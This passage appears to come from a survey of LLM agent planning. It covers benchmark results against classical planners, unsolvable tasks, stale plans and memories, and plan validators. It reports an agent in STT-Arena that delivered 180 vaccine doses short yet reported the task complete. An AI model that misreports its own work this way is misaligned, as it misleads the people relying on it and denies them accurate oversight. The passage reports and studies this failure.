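Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated this kind of test with stronger models and harder tasks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new set includes Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's commonly used Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Each model worked without tools and received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common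 pitfalls. The validator VAL checked every plan, and a single invalid step meant failure.

| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

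Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners and a winner at the 2023 competition, but slightly fewer when the names were scrambled. Some of the plans had more than 200 steps. If a model got each step right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent and could not be corrected, a plan that long would be correct less than 2% of the time. But a reasoning model can find and correct mistakes before it gives its answer.

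Results differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, a resource-management domain, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

Recall of known puzzles may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a little on the scrambled tasks, but it can't explain most of the model's success. In its reasoning, the model often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, for example identifying a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban. It never recognised the other four, yet in each of those it solved only one to four fewer tasks than it did with normal names.

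The classical planners ran on one processor core, with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and typically finished within seconds. The language models needed far more computing power and energy. Their failures are also more dangerous, because a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid, whereas a sound classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing. Corrêa and colleagues could discard invalid plans because they had a validator.

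### Why another experiment gave a bleaker result

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from 1,800 runs with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions. GPT-4o did best, scoring 78% for written plans and 40% for acting, as mentioned earlier.

The two studies disagree mostly because they tested different models. Corrêa and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that, like GPT-4o, does no long reasoning before it answers. It solved 20 of their 360 tasks, or about 6%. GPT-4o's 78% therefore seems to reflect easier tasks. The shortest solutions in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues took between 2 and 63 actions. Models without long reasoning planned badly in both experiments, and only Corrêa and colleagues tested models that reason at length, which planned well.

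Corrêa and colleagues gave the rules in PDDL, while Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave them in plain English and kept the PDDL model hidden. The English descriptions still stated every action's requirements and effects, so the language models didn't have to guess the rules. Neither study gave the same tasks to the same language models in both formats, so the results don't show how much the format mattered.

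A weaker model can produce fewer valid plans when only the wording of a task changes. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with progressively more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same, and the model always attempted a plan, but its share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%.

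Acting scored low partly because one impossible action ended the run. Many real tools reject a bad call with an error message, and the agent can then try something else. Agents in this test could not, so the 40% measures how often they finished without attempting a single impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a less strict rule would favour the acting agents.

But the rule can't explain the whole drop from 78%, because one impossible step also made a written plan invalid. An acting agent could retrieve the full task description with four queries, write the plan that the offline model would have written, and carry it out within the call limit. The researchers prove that an agent could always have matched the planner this way, but the agents didn't use this option well.

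More elaborate prompting helped little. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step before planning raised its score from 57.5% to 77.5%, but this method used about three times as many tokens, averaged over the four models. Having a model criticise and redraft its plan used five times as many tokens and never raised the score by more than five percentage points. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model explore and score several partial plans, used 22 times as many tokens and did worse than a direct request for three of the four models. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

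The kitchen results are harder to reconcile with those of Corrêa and colleagues, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are recent, strong models. One difference is that PDDL lists everything that matters to each action, whereas Lu and colleagues described the cooking tasks in ordinary language. They also penalised hazards that a planner has to identify without being told, such as a contaminated board or an appliance left on. Together, the results suggest that strong models can plan well from a complete set of rules but do worse when they have to supply some of the rules from general knowledge. Agents in homes and offices usually have to supply some of the rules this way.

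### Goals that no plan can achieve

If no valid plan exists for a goal, the goal is unachievable and every plan an agent proposes for it is infeasible. Recognising this can be harder than planning, because one valid plan is enough to prove that a goal is achievable, while proving that it is unachievable means ruling out every possible sequence of actions.

An infeasible plan may begin with steps that look fine. In one unsolvable task that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built, a package has to travel by truck, then by aeroplane, then by truck again, but the destination city has no truck. An agent can load the package, drive it to the airport and fly it to the destination city before reaching a step it cannot carry out.

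Models recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. Of the 22 correct answers from models that planned without acting, 13 came from a single task, in which a robot had to carry balls but neither of its grippers was free or holding a ball. Picking up a ball needs a free gripper, and freeing a gripper means dropping a ball that it holds, so the robot could never start, and this is visible at the first step. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared the goal unachievable only once.

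OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did somewhat better but still recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in a 2024 study cited by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested nine newer models on 1,036 tasks designed to be impossible. To create these tasks, they had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve ordinary tool-using tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked 283 of the resulting tasks and found that more than 94% were impossible. Before starting each task, the models had to judge whether it was feasible and stop if it wasn't.

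GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. The rates were higher on tasks from τ-bench, which involve long customer-service conversations, reaching 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Skill at the original tasks was a poor guide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of them than any other model, but it wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. (An agent that always stopped would have a perfect score on this measure, so the measure makes sense only alongside success on feasible tasks.)

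How easily a model recognises an impossible task depends on what makes it impossible. Sun and colleagues altered 100 tasks in four ways, and recorded how often each model refused:

| What makes the task impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constraints contradict each other | 80% | 65% | 72% | 60–80% |
| Necessary information is missing | 40% | 43% | 19% | 6–65% |
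| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% | 2–75% |
| The model cannot see a necessary image | 89% | 16% | 53% | 11–89% |

Every model refused at least 60% of the tasks whose prompts contained contradictory constraints. To detect missing information or a missing tool, a model has to work out what the task needs and notice that some of it is missing.

Training may partly explain why models tend not to refuse such plans. In experiments on reasoning problems with built-in contradictions, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) found that models did not learn to detect unsolvable problems unless their training included examples of them. When training penalised needless refusals but included no unsolvable problems, the models stopped refusing altogether. A model trained mainly on solvable tasks could easily learn the same behaviour.

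The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed but mostly favourable. With extended reasoning, ten models in *TRIAGE* (2026) recognised an average of 47% of unanswerable problems, up from 26%, though two of them did not improve. Cheng and colleagues also found that switching on reasoning consistently helped models detect impossible tasks. However, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a study in which training for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in the household-robot tests described earlier suggest a similar effect.

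Having one model plan and another carry out the plan may help more. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell from 54.6% to 17.5%.

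## How a sound plan goes out of date

The plans in the last two sections would have failed even if the world had stood still. An agent can also write a valid plan and then carry it out in a world that has changed. For the traveller who wants to swap a morning flight for an evening one, this can happen in several ways:

| Cause | What happens | The agent's next call |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else changes the state | The airline moves the evening flight from 19:00 to 17:00 | Sends a confirmation with the old time |
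| Time passes | The 24-hour limit for cancelling runs out while the agent waits for the traveller to answer a question | Cancels the ticket against the rules, through an interface that doesn't check them |
| The model takes time to think | The last evening seat sells during two minutes of reasoning | Cancels the morning ticket |
| A stored memory outlives its truth | The agent's notes name a "usual airline" that the traveller has stopped using | Books with that airline |
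| The agent misses the consequences of a change | The agent reads that the flight now leaves from another airport, but doesn't revise its plan for a taxi | Orders a taxi to the old airport |

Strictly speaking, a plan made today from last year's notes is infeasible rather than stale, because it was never valid. But the cause is similar, since a fact that was true when the agent stored it is no longer true.

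### Why nothing warns the agent

All five calls in the table succeed. A tool returns an error only if it checks the fact that has changed. A tool that cancels tickets normally doesn't check whether a different flight has seats, and a mail server delivers a confirmation whether or not it is true.

The agent's own records don't help either, because its next call depends only on its history $h$. When the last seat sells, the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, but $h$ stays the same, so the next call $\pi(h)$ is the same in both states. (If the model samples its output, the probability of each possible call is the same.) Rereading the context doesn't reveal the sale, because the recorded seat count still agrees with the plan, so the agent needs a new observation to distinguish $s$ from $s'$.

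An outdated message history may interfere with a new plan even after the agent learns of a change. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) reports 120 runs in which a requirement changed while GPT-5 was partway through a task. When GPT-5 kept its work and the full message history, it passed 11% of the time, no better than when it started again. When it kept the work but replaced the history with a summary of what was done and what remained, it passed 52% of the time. The runs didn't test whether an agent notices a change for itself.

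### Other people, the clock and the model's own delay

An agent can foresee some changes. If a flight offer lasts half an hour, the agent can compare its expiry time with when it expects to book. But sales and schedule changes usually come without notice, and an attacker can change something between the agent's check and its action.

If a fact has a constant chance of changing, at rate $\lambda$, the probability that it has changed after a time $\tau$ is

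$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

Suppose the last seat on a flight takes 30 minutes to sell on average. The chance that it has sold is about 0.6% after ten seconds, 15% after five minutes and 86% after an hour. If a plan depends on several facts that change independently, the rates at which they change add up. A plan that depends on six facts that each take 30 minutes to change on average has a 15% chance of being out of date after 50 seconds.

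In many tests of agents, the simulated world waits while the model reasons, which hides the effect of thinking time. In the benchmark *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the clock runs while the model generates text, so messages can arrive and deadlines can pass during its reasoning. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, calendars, shopping and cabs. In one scenario, the agent asks the user's colleagues who should order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

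The table compares GPT-5's success on time-sensitive scenarios with its success on scenarios that mainly require a long series of actions in the right order:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Long series of actions | Time-sensitive scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at the ordinary tasks but worse at the urgent ones, where it could often work out what to do, but not in time. When the researchers stopped counting the time it spent generating text, its score at high effort on the urgent scenarios rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

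Missed deadlines probably account for much of this loss, so the scores don't measure staleness alone. Some scenarios also required several actions at nearly the same time, which the test software couldn't fully support. The models date from 2025, and faster ones may do better. Still, a model that reasons longer before acting acts on older facts.

Gaia2 also has scenarios in which the agent must adapt to a change, such as a friend's message suggesting a different time to view a property. The software adds notifications of important events to the agent's context before each call to the model. Even so, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best score on these scenarios, at 42.1%. GPT-5 at high effort, which had the best overall score on the benchmark (also 42.1%), scored 40.4% on them.

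### Memories that outlive their truth

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an agent may also inherit a plan from another agent. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, treat outdated notes. When a task depended on a stored preference and the prompt contained only an outdated version, the models followed it 92–100% of the time. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the prompt showed that the preference had changed.

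The more informative tests put current information beside the outdated note. For example, the calendar lists a meeting in Room B, while the note lists it in Room A. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note, but as the researchers made the note look more current, the model followed it in 2%, then 94%, then 100% of cases. Dating the note one day later than the calendar entry was enough to cause a jump in this rate. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they erred by relying on a misleading date. A memory system could create such a date by accident, for instance by copying an old fact into a new summary and giving the fact the date it was copied.

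Memory software can also return facts it has already marked as outdated. According to *StaleBench* (2026), Graphiti, a deployed memory system, marks old facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the marks. A booking agent that relied on such a search could still receive the old airline's name.

An outdated memory can be worse than none. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested this with FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. The agent was given a memory containing one note per square, 64 in all, on whether that square was safe. The researchers then turned some safe squares into holes and some holes into safe squares, always leaving a route to the goal. For the results below, they changed clusters of squares before the agent set off, which made about 14% of the notes false. The agent could see the whole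 current map at every step. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 250 attempts in which the agent died.

| Model | Unchecked memory | Memory after a check for false notes | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 31.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

With the unchecked memory, GPT-4o's fatal attempts lasted 8.5 steps on average and its successful ones 14.5. Sun and Zhang interpret this as the agent following false notes straight into holes. All four models died least often without any memory, but the visible map already contained everything the agent needed. An agent that can see only part of its surroundings would lose more by discarding its memory.

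GPT-4o also died in 28% of attempts when given only a correct map, so false notes were only part of the problem. It did no better when the researchers told it which notes were false than when it found them itself. Sun and Zhang report that it sometimes stepped into a hole even after the check had removed the note that marked that square as safe.

The check also depends on whether the model can read the map. The study measures accuracy with F1, a score that falls when a model misses false notes or flags true ones, and equals 1 for a perfect check. All four models averaged above 0.88 when the map was given as text. When the same map was given as an image, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 scored 0.067. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the notes that called a hole safe and 5.0% of the notes that correctly called a square safe. It apparently made almost no use of the image, though it gave fluent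 reasons for its judgements.

### Noticing a change but missing its consequences

A user tells an assistant that they cycle to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The injury should change the assistant's answer when the user next asks for a commuting plan, even if the message about it didn't mention cycling. If the user has a flight booked, the assistant should also ask whether they need a wheelchair or a longer connection.

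Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios like this one and hid the two messages in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does. Each scenario has three questions, which test whether the model:

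- notices that the old fact no longer holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?");
- rejects a request that assumes the old fact, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day;
- changes its advice in response to an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan.

In the table, each pair of percentages gives the score for changes to the same fact, then the score for changes that undermine another fact.

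| Model | Notices | Rejects | Changes its advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |

(The Claude scores come from the project's code repository, also called *STALE*.)

The low scores for rejecting requests may exaggerate the problem. A request in which the user claims to ride every day is newer than the message about the leg, so a model could reasonably treat it as an update. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, though a careful assistant might ask first. The ordinary requests are a fairer test because they don't assume the old fact. On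 those, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 29% of the time when the same fact had changed and 45% when the change was indirect.

Adding a memory system usually didn't help. The best of the five existing systems, LightMem, scored 17.8% overall with the small model GPT-4o-mini. When new information arrived, LightMem's search found the relevant old note in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating, so old notes stayed in memory alongside new ones. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that checks whether related old notes still hold when it stores a new one. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Even with CUPMem, the model gave suitably changed advice in only 32% of cases where the same fact had changed and 43% of the indirect cases.

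Advice can depend on an old fact without stating it. A list of weekend outings near Seattle may assume the user still lives there without saying so. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) used GPT-5.5 to find outdated assumptions in draft answers to the STALE questions. It found 88% of those in answers about whether the old fact still held and all of those in answers to requests that assumed it, but only 38% of those in answers to ordinary requests. Sun and He therefore added a check that tests the draft against each fact that has changed. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts from retrieved memories, the full process of checking and repair raised the overall score from 39.5% to 73.6%.

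Plans leave their assumptions unstated. "Order a taxi for 16:30" doesn't mention the departure time it depends on, so an agent that updates the departure time in its notes may not change the taxi time.

### Changes in the middle of a task

The STALE questions require only an answer. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, tested agents that had to complete a task with tools while the world changed around them. Each of the 227 tasks has at least one trigger $\phi$, with a condition $c_\phi$ and an effect $e_\phi$. When the current state, time and place satisfy $c_\phi$, the simulator replaces the state $s$ with $e_\phi(s)$, and it may also withdraw a tool. The tasks include nine kinds of conflict:

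| What changes | Conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Window expiry | A hotel booking times out while the agent is planning |
| Time | Priority reorder | A flight moves earlier, so the transfers no longer fit |
| Time | Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight |
| Place | Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle is now at a different depot |
| Place | Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops every delivery from it |
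| Place | Route restriction | New customs rules close a route across a border |
| Both | Resource shift | Peak demand draws cars away from residential areas |
| Both | Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts stock in regional warehouses |
| Both | Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its slot because a clock has drifted |

To build a task, a language model writes a blueprint containing the user's goal, a series of calls that would achieve it if nothing changed, the trigger for a change, its effect, and the steps needed to recover. In one example, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, the clinic shortens its hours and the delivery deadline moves from 17:00 to 10:00, so the agent has to arrange a faster delivery.

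One agent then writes a plan assuming that nothing will change, and another runs it in the changing environment. The researchers kept a task only if the trigger fired as intended, had the intended effect and stopped the original plan from reaching the goal, so an agent can't pass by sticking to the obvious plan. In 30 of the tasks, the change makes the goal impossible to achieve, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

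Three people checked the final tasks, but some errors may remain. In the insulin blueprint, for example, the user wants delivery before 8:00, but the grading checklist only requires delivery before 10:00.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks passed over three runs.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.39 |
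| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.92 |

The leading models' scores are too close together for their order to mean much. The impossible tasks also raised their overall scores somewhat, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed only about 33% of the solvable ones. Extra attempts helped, but even the best model given eight tries at each task succeeded at least once on fewer than half of the tasks. These results date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Miaow-Lab's *STT-Arena* (2026), the benchmark's code repository, listed the same best score that month and no scores for later models.

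Models coped fairly well with expired windows, vehicles in the wrong place and shifted resources. They did badly with reordered priorities, closed routes, cascading failures and missed handoffs, where one change tends to affect several later steps.

Hui and colleagues also tested four models on versions of the tasks without the triggers. All four scored lower when the environment changed, and their ranking shifted substantially, so a model's rank in an unchanging environment is a poor guide to how well it adapts. The drop in scores doesn't measure only how hard it is to notice a change, because the agent also has to plan and carry out a recovery. The two versions also used different grading checklists, because the researchers had to rewrite them for the unchanging tasks.

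By comparing successful and failed runs, they found three common failures. One is to keep acting on the old state. In an irrigation task, the agent assumed that a watering schedule existed and asked for it by a guessed name. The tool replied that it could not find the schedule, and the agent tried more than 20 other names instead of checking whether there was a schedule at all. (Nothing in the published account shows that the schedule had ever existed, so this particular plan may have been infeasible from the start.)

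Agents also misread the cause of a change. While one agent was booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam, a new rule made the passenger ineligible for that route without a transit visa. The booking tool reported the passenger as ineligible, but the agent treated the error as a typing mistake or a temporary fault. It tried different spellings of the passenger and flight numbers, confirmed that the flight still had seats, and tried again. Finally it switched to a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

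The remaining failure is to change the plan without checking that the result still meets the goal. An agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic, but the refrigeration failed at the warehouse storing them. The agent found 320 doses at a second warehouse and sent them. Every call in the new plan succeeded, and the agent reported the task complete, although the delivery was 180 doses short. A third warehouse had 200 doses, but the agent never looked there.

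Training can reduce these failures. Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of similar tasks, after removing blind retries from the examples and adding checks of the final state. This raised its overall score from 10.6% to 25.1%, and further training by trial and error raised it to 27.2%, about level with the much larger GLM-5.1. Over both stages, its score on impossible tasks rose from 10% to 64%, higher than any other model's. The same process produced the training and test tasks, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

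## Checking the whole plan before it starts

A validator tests a complete plan before any tool runs by working out the state each action would produce and comparing it with what the next action needs.

### How a validator works

The validator stores the state as a set of facts. Each action $a$ comes with three further sets: the facts it needs, $\text{pre}(a)$, the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. If the current state $s$ contains everything in $\text{pre}(a)$, the next state is

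$$\gamma(s,a) = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

If anything is missing, the plan fails. The whole algorithm fits in a few lines of Python:

```
def validate(state, plan, goal, actions):
    for i, name in enumerate(plan, start=1):
        if name not in actions:
            return f"step {i}: no action called {name}"
        a = actions[name]
        missing = a.pre - state
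        if missing:
            return f"step {i}, {name}: needs {missing}"
        state = (state - a.delete) | a.add
    unmet = goal - state
    return f"goal not reached: needs {unmet}" if unmet else "valid"
```

The table shows two runs on the flight plan, with one evening seat left. In the first run the fare allows cancellation (a "flexible fare"), and in the second it doesn't.

| Step | Needs | State afterwards, flexible fare | State afterwards, fixed fare |
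|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | morning ticket, flexible fare, evening seat | morning ticket, evening seat |
| 1. Read evening seats | Nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2. Cancel morning ticket | morning ticket, flexible fare | no ticket, flexible fare, evening seat | `step 2, cancel: needs {flexible fare}` |
| 3. Book evening seat | no ticket, evening seat | evening ticket, flexible fare | Not reached |
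| 4. Send confirmation | evening ticket | evening ticket, flexible fare, confirmation | Not reached |

The goal consists of the evening ticket and the confirmation, so the first run returns "valid". (The state has to include "no ticket" as a fact in its own right, because this code can only test whether a fact is present.)

Other faults produce other messages. If the model made up the booking tool, the message is `step 3: no action called book`. If the plan books before it cancels, the message is `step 2, book: needs {no ticket}`. If the plan leaves out the last step, the message is `goal not reached: needs {confirmation}`.

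The validator stops at the first fault, so a plan with three faults may need several runs. Each run takes little computation because it makes one pass through the plan, whereas a planner may have to search a huge number of possible sequences. A rejection applies only to the plan tested, so another plan may still reach the goal.

### What "valid" guarantees

The validator never touches the airline. It works with a model of the start state, the actions and the goal, which we can write as $\hat{s}_0$, $\hat{\gamma}$ and $\hat{G}$ to distinguish them from the real ones. The result "valid" means that

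$$\hat{\gamma}\big(\dots\hat{\gamma}(\hat{\gamma}(\hat{s}_0, a_1), a_2)\dots, a_T\big) \in \hat{G}.$$

This check proves only that the plan works in the model. It will also work at the airline if the model is right about everything the plan depends on, nothing relevant changes after the check, and the agent carries out the plan as written.

Any part of the model can be wrong. The hour-old seat count described earlier is a mistake in $\hat{s}_0$, and the missing fare rule is a mistake in $\hat{\gamma}$. If $\hat{G}$ leaves out the confirmation, the validator approves a plan that never sends one. A mistake can also cause a needless block, as when the validator rejects a plan that would have worked because the model still includes a rule that the airline has dropped.

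Most of the difficulty is in getting a good model. A person can write the model by hand, software can build part of it from a map and an instruction, or a language model can write it from a description in English.

### LLM-Modulo

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues named the pairing of a language model with external validators "LLM-Modulo" in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The model proposes a plan and the validators test it. If they find a fault, their message goes into the next prompt and the model tries again, until a plan passes or the budget runs out.

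This arrangement lets an unreliable planner produce reliable plans, because the loop accepts only plans that pass the validator's checks. How trustworthy an accepted plan is depends on the validator and its model of the world. A better language model makes the loop succeed more often and in fewer rounds, but it doesn't make accepted plans more trustworthy.

### Rules written by hand

VAL, the validator that checked the plans of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the classical planners described earlier, dates from a 2004 paper by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox. It reads PDDL files that define the actions, the start state and the goal, and then tests a plan against them. It also handles effects that build up continuously, such as a tank filling while a tap runs. In PDDL, the cancellation might look like this:

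```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?p - person ?t - ticket)
  :precondition (and (holds ?p ?t) (flexible ?t))
  :effect (and (not (holds ?p ?t)) (no-ticket ?p)))
```

Someone who knows the airline's rules has to write such a definition for every action and revise it when the rules change. This may be a small job for a few dozen tools with clear rules. It is much harder for a household robot, because classical methods have only the common-sense knowledge that someone has written into the rules, as *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) points out. The paper gives the example of a robot that tries to pour water into an upside-down glass. VAL would approve the step unless someone had made "the glass is upright" a precondition.

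A language model can write the PDDL instead, but the result may be valid PDDL that describes the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues report that on Planetarium, a benchmark for turning English descriptions into PDDL problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of its answers. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones probably do better, but when any model makes this mistake, VAL can still approve a plan for the wrong problem because it only checks the plan against the files it is given.

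### A graph that also corrects the plan

A validator's message often shows how to fix the plan. If a robot can't grasp a cup because it is too far away, it should go to the cup first, and working that out doesn't require a language model. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this observation.

GAVEL represents a house as a graph whose nodes are rooms, objects and the robot. Edges record relations such as "inside", "on top of" and "holding", and each object can have labels such as "open" or "washed". The robot has nine actions, including going to an object, grasping it, opening a container and switching on an appliance. An action is possible only if the robot is near the object, the object allows the action, the gripper is in the right state, and any container around the object is open.

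Wang and colleagues write $G_t$ for the graph the robot believes in and $G_t^\star$ for the hidden physical state. The system validates a plan on $G_t$ in the way shown above, with one addition. A plan must also leave things safe, by closing any container it opened and switching off any hazardous appliance it switched on. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan for each task in the instruction.
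2. The validator runs the plan on the graph. If the plan passes, this part is finished.
3. If the action rules imply a correction, the program edits the plan and runs the validator again.
4. If they don't, or if the edit brings back a plan that the program has already tried, the fault goes back to the language model, which gets around five attempts in all.

Suppose the plan starts with grasping a plate that is in a closed cupboard. The program inserts steps to go to the cupboard and open it, and later adds one to close it. But if the instruction is to wash the plate and the plan never does so, the language model has to supply the missing step of running the dishwasher.

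Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated household tasks whose reference plans took 8 to 17 actions. The table gives the success rate and the average number of calls to the language model.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.8% (1 call) | 41.2% (1 call) |
| Faults go back to the language model | 55.4% (3.4 calls) | 76.4% (2.7 calls) |
| Program edits the plan, no second call | 67.7% (1 call) | 76.2% (1 call) |
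| GAVEL, which does both | 88.8% (1.7 calls) | 91.8% (1.5 calls) |

For these small models, editing plans by rule did at least as well as asking the model to try again, with far fewer calls. Larger models also improved on 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rising from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%. Their average planning time rose by at most 0.2 seconds, which suggests that the program fixed nearly all their faults without calling the model again. These larger models seem to have understood the tasks but left out routine steps.

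The graph can't replace the language model. In the same study, a planner that used only the differences between the current graph and the goal graph completed 60.2% of 500 combined instructions. It failed on exactly those that needed an appliance to wash, dry or cook something.

The robot often doesn't know where an object is. The room GAVEL rated most likely was correct for only 47% of 832 test queries, so GAVEL keeps a probability for every room. After each task, it updates these probabilities using what the robot has seen and chooses a new order for the remaining tasks. It then validates the remaining plans again as one sequence, because a step in one task could make another fail. This shortened the robot's travel by about 5% compared with committing to the most likely room and a fixed order.

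These results show what validation can do when the model of the world is nearly perfect. The graph's rules and the simulator's rules cover the same nine actions, and neither set covers whether a real arm could reach the shelf. The remaining errors came mostly from misreading the instruction. Of GAVEL's 38 failures in a run of the 500 combined instructions, 21 arose when it extracted the wrong objects from the text, and only five came from plans that the robot could not carry out. GAVEL also needs a map of the rooms in advance and small trained models to turn each instruction into a goal. If one of those models gets the goal wrong, the validator checks the plan against the wrong goal.

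### Translating the plan for a model checker

A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible run of a system has some property. Engineers use model checkers for hardware and safety-critical software. In an October 2025 case study, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had a language model translate plans into a form a model checker can read, so that nobody had to write the rules by hand.

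The language model receives the rules, the start state, the goal and the plan in English. It turns them into a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, the possible start states, the allowed transitions between states, and the facts true in each state. Every fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and a counter called "stage" keeps the actions in the planned order. The goal becomes a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, in which $F(\text{goal})$ means that the goal holds at some point. The model checker NuSMV then looks for an allowed sequence of states that violates the formula.

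The test used a simplified task from PlanBench, in which the answer is either "valid" or "invalid". For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly, without translation.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.9% |
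| GPT-4o judges directly | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 judges directly | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0% |

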